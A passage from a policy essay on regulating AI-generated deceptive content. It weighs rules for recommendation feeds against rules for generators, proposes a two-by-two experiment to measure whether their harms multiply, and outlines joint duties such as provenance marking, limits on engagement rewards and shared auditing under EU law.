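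The main argument for concentrating on ranking is Kapoor and Narayanan's point that distribution is the bottleneck for deceptive content. A rule on ranking works the same way whether a fake comes from a commercial generator or an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run), or is an old photo with a false caption. Each feed also has one operator, whom a regulator can question and fine, while the people who post fakes may be anonymous and abroad.

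This argument is much weaker when a few viewers are enough to cause harm. If thirty classmates see a fake nude of a pupil in a private chat that no algorithm ranks, it can ruin her year. Deciding to govern ranking also leaves open what the ranker should promote instead, and a government that makes that choice could favour its own supporters.

#### Govern generators

People who want rules for generators can point to these private harms. A generator that blocks requests to undress people prevents the images from being made, while a platform can only limit their spread afterward. A few companies make the most capable video generators, so a regulator can reach many users through each company.

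Sam Gregory, who heads Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI, makes a related complaint about OpenAI's Sora. He says the app normalised uncertainty about whether the videos people see are real, and that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone" (Field, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*). People had already carried Sora's videos to other platforms, so rules on Sora's own feed would not have prevented the effect he describes.

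Open-weight models are the main difficulty. The AI Act's marking duty covers finished open-source systems but not models released on their own, though the Commission encourages their makers to add marks. Someone who downloads a model can often switch off its safeguards, so strict rules for commercial generators may push the worst users toward open ones. Such rules would still reduce casual misuse, since most people who tagged Grok would probably not have installed a model themselves.

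#### Govern both together

Vergnolle makes the clearest argument for joint rules in her account of Grok. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system" under Article 34, so X should have included it in its risk assessment. She wants the Commission to define related systems so that platforms can't leave out services they have built in. Her legal argument is persuasive because Article 34 is worded broadly and Grok posted directly on X. If platforms can choose which parts of their service to assess, an accurate report may still leave out the part that causes the harm.

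The recitals to the 2026 amendments similarly explain that the Commission should supervise AI systems inside large platforms because these platforms can cause "complex and large societal harms" and because enforcement under the two laws should be coherent.

Joint duties would be easiest to enforce against the few companies that own both a feed and a generator. But most of the operations described earlier don't depend on one company owning both. The Vietnamese-run Facebook pages, for example, didn't need Meta's generators to profit from Meta's ranking. A joint rule that applied only to those companies would miss such operations.

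#### Hold back

Simon and Altay argue that the predicted flood of deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections had little effect. Nobody has measured whether ranking favours generated posts over otherwise similar posts, and research has not shown whether engagement training makes real ads less truthful. A law written now could fix the wrong problem, and it would be hard to repeal once companies had built their systems around it.

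Supporters of this view also worry about free speech. NetChoice, the trade association behind the *Moody* case, argues that choosing what to show is editorial judgement, which the government may not direct. Detection software wrongly flags some human work, so a law that required platforms to demote suspected AI content would suppress some lawful speech. Governments can also use power over ranking to shape opinion, as in China, where the provisions on algorithmic recommendation require services to promote "mainstream values".

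Vergnolle shares some of this caution. She asks whether new provisions such as the ban on undressing apps are better than vigorous enforcement of existing ones, and she notes that the US government is pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less. But thin evidence is a reason to delay only if more evidence is coming. Platforms hold most of the data, so unless they are required to share it, the delay could be indefinite. The case for delay is also much weaker for abuse images, which are clearly harmful and illegal.

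### Do the harms add or multiply?

The disagreement over joint rules is about how harm from generation combines with harm from ranking. Suppose a platform carries 100 fake videos that each get 1,000 views, or 100,000 views in total. A better generator that doubles the number of fakes would add 100,000 views, and so would a ranking change that doubles the views per fake. A regulator who adds the two increases to the original total would expect 300,000 views if both happened, but 200 fakes with 2,000 views each get 400,000.

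Harm from exposure therefore tends to multiply while viewers have attention to spare. Once fakes compete for the same viewers, each one gets fewer views as more are made, and the total falls below 400,000. But making an abuse image does some harm to the person in it however few people see it, and wider distribution adds to that harm.

If the harms from generation and ranking only add, one authority can regulate generators and another can regulate feeds, and neither needs to know what the other finds. If the harms multiply, each authority will underestimate the benefit of its own rule unless it accounts for the other part. But multiplication alone doesn't make joint rules necessary, because if a rule on ranking reduced the views of fakes to almost nothing, it wouldn't matter how many a generator made. Joint duties are most useful when no single rule can eliminate its part of the problem, or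 when the combination creates a risk that neither part has alone, as when a generator learns from the feed.

### A two-by-two test

A company that owns a generator and a feed could measure this directly. It would train one generator on engagement and an otherwise identical one on human ratings of quality. Posts from each would go to some users through an engagement-ranked feed and to others through a random selection from the same eligible posts. Fact-checkers who don't know which group a post came from would then count views of false claims in each of the four groups.

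The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented numbers of such views per 1,000 views.

| Generator | Feed | If harms add | If harms multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on quality | Random | 2 | 2 |
| Trained on engagement | Random | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on quality | Engagement-ranked | 5 | 5 |
| Trained on engagement | Engagement-ranked | 9 | 15 |

The first three rows are identical, so tests of each part alone can't tell the two cases apart. The fourth row is necessary to calculate the interaction:

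interaction = both − generator alone − ranking alone + neither

In the adding case this is 9 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 0. In the multiplying case it is 15 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 6, the harm that two separate assessments would miss. A negative result would mean the parts partly replace each other, for instance because engagement ranking already selects the most sensational posts whichever generator made them.

ByteDance has run half of this test for advertisements. On traffic that skips ranking, it compared its generator with and without reward training. Repeating the comparison on ranked traffic would provide the other two groups, but the company would also have to check the ads for false claims, which it hasn't reported doing.

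The test needs many users because an interaction is harder to detect than an average effect. With four equal groups, detecting an interaction as large as the average effect of ranking takes about four times as many users as detecting that effect. An interaction half that size takes about sixteen times as many. Very large platforms have enough users for this, but a small pilot that found no interaction would be weak evidence that none exists.

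A week-long test would also miss any feedback loop. To capture one, the company could give each group its own copy of the generator and retrain that copy only on that group's responses. An interaction that grew with every round would be much stronger evidence for joint rules than a single measurement. No company appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence is a simulation by Li and colleagues, in which fake engagement raised exposure under popularity and feedback ranking but not under random ranking.

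### What joint duties could contain

**Assessing the combined system.** Before a platform launches a generator inside its feed, it could test what happens when users request harmful content and the system publishes the result. For Grok, the test would have covered requests to undress someone in a photo, how many people would see the reply, and how long X would take to remove it. The DSA's Article 34 arguably requires such testing already, so the Commission could start with guidance on what counts as a related system.

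If another firm owns the generator, the platform can test the generator's output but not its training data or internal safeguards. The platform could require the firm to share its safety tests before building the generator into its service. With open-weight models, there may be no firm to ask, but the platform could still assess how people use its service, which Article 34 also covers, by sampling uploads and measuring how far generated ones spread.

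**Limiting engagement rewards.** A rule could require companies that train a generator on clicks or watch time to add a second reward for accuracy or for viewers' later satisfaction. ByteDance's experiment with a reward for human standards suggests that companies might lose little by doing this. Compliance would be hard to check, though, because a company could give the second reward a tiny weight or choose one that correlates with clicks. An auditor would have to see the reward weights and test the resulting model. A rule could instead set a standard for the output, such as a maximum rate of false claims in a random sample.

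This duty works only when a company controls the training. If the generator and the feed have separate owners, a regulator could restrict the sale or transfer of engagement data for training generators. But anyone can still read public view counts, and a producer could train a small open model on the results of past posts. For those producers, the platform's payment rules are probably a better tool than a rule on training.

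**Preserving provenance data through to ranking.** The generator would mark each file, and the platform would keep the mark with the post and pass it to the ranking system. Much of the benefit would come from measurement, because a platform that knows which eligible posts carry a mark can calculate whether ranking amplifies them. It can do this without demoting marked posts, and demotion would give producers a reason to remove the marks.

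Separate ownership of the generator and the platform doesn't prevent marking from working if everyone uses the same standard, and both China's measures and California's AB 853 allow for it. Open-weight models are a much bigger problem because users can remove the code that adds the mark. California's rule for hosting sites makes unmarked systems harder to find, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

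Scott and Jahangir report that TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. If that figure is worldwide, the year's total is less than a third of the number of videos and other posts that Steel and colleagues estimated for a single day in 2024. Scott and Jahangir say it's unclear whether the figure includes all the synthetic content on TikTok. An amplification ratio based only on marked posts could therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether unmarked synthetic posts spread further than marked ones.

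Regulators could have one team of auditors examine the generator's training rewards and the feed's ranking records together. Under the EU's current rules, a company can block part of this by refusing to let officials use information gathered under one law to enforce the other. The EU could remove this consent requirement for systems that combine a generator and a feed, though companies would object that doing so weakens their right to know what they are accused of under each law.

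When different companies own the generator and the platform, the generator's owner could keep a digital fingerprint of every output and let auditors match the fingerprints against posts on the platform. Neither company would need to see the other's records. Matching could also reveal who made a satirical video of a politician, so the auditors would need strict limits on what they could look up and share. Open-weight models leave no central record of their output. Auditors can download and study these models, but they can't learn from them who used them, so they would have to rely on the platform's data about accounts and reach.
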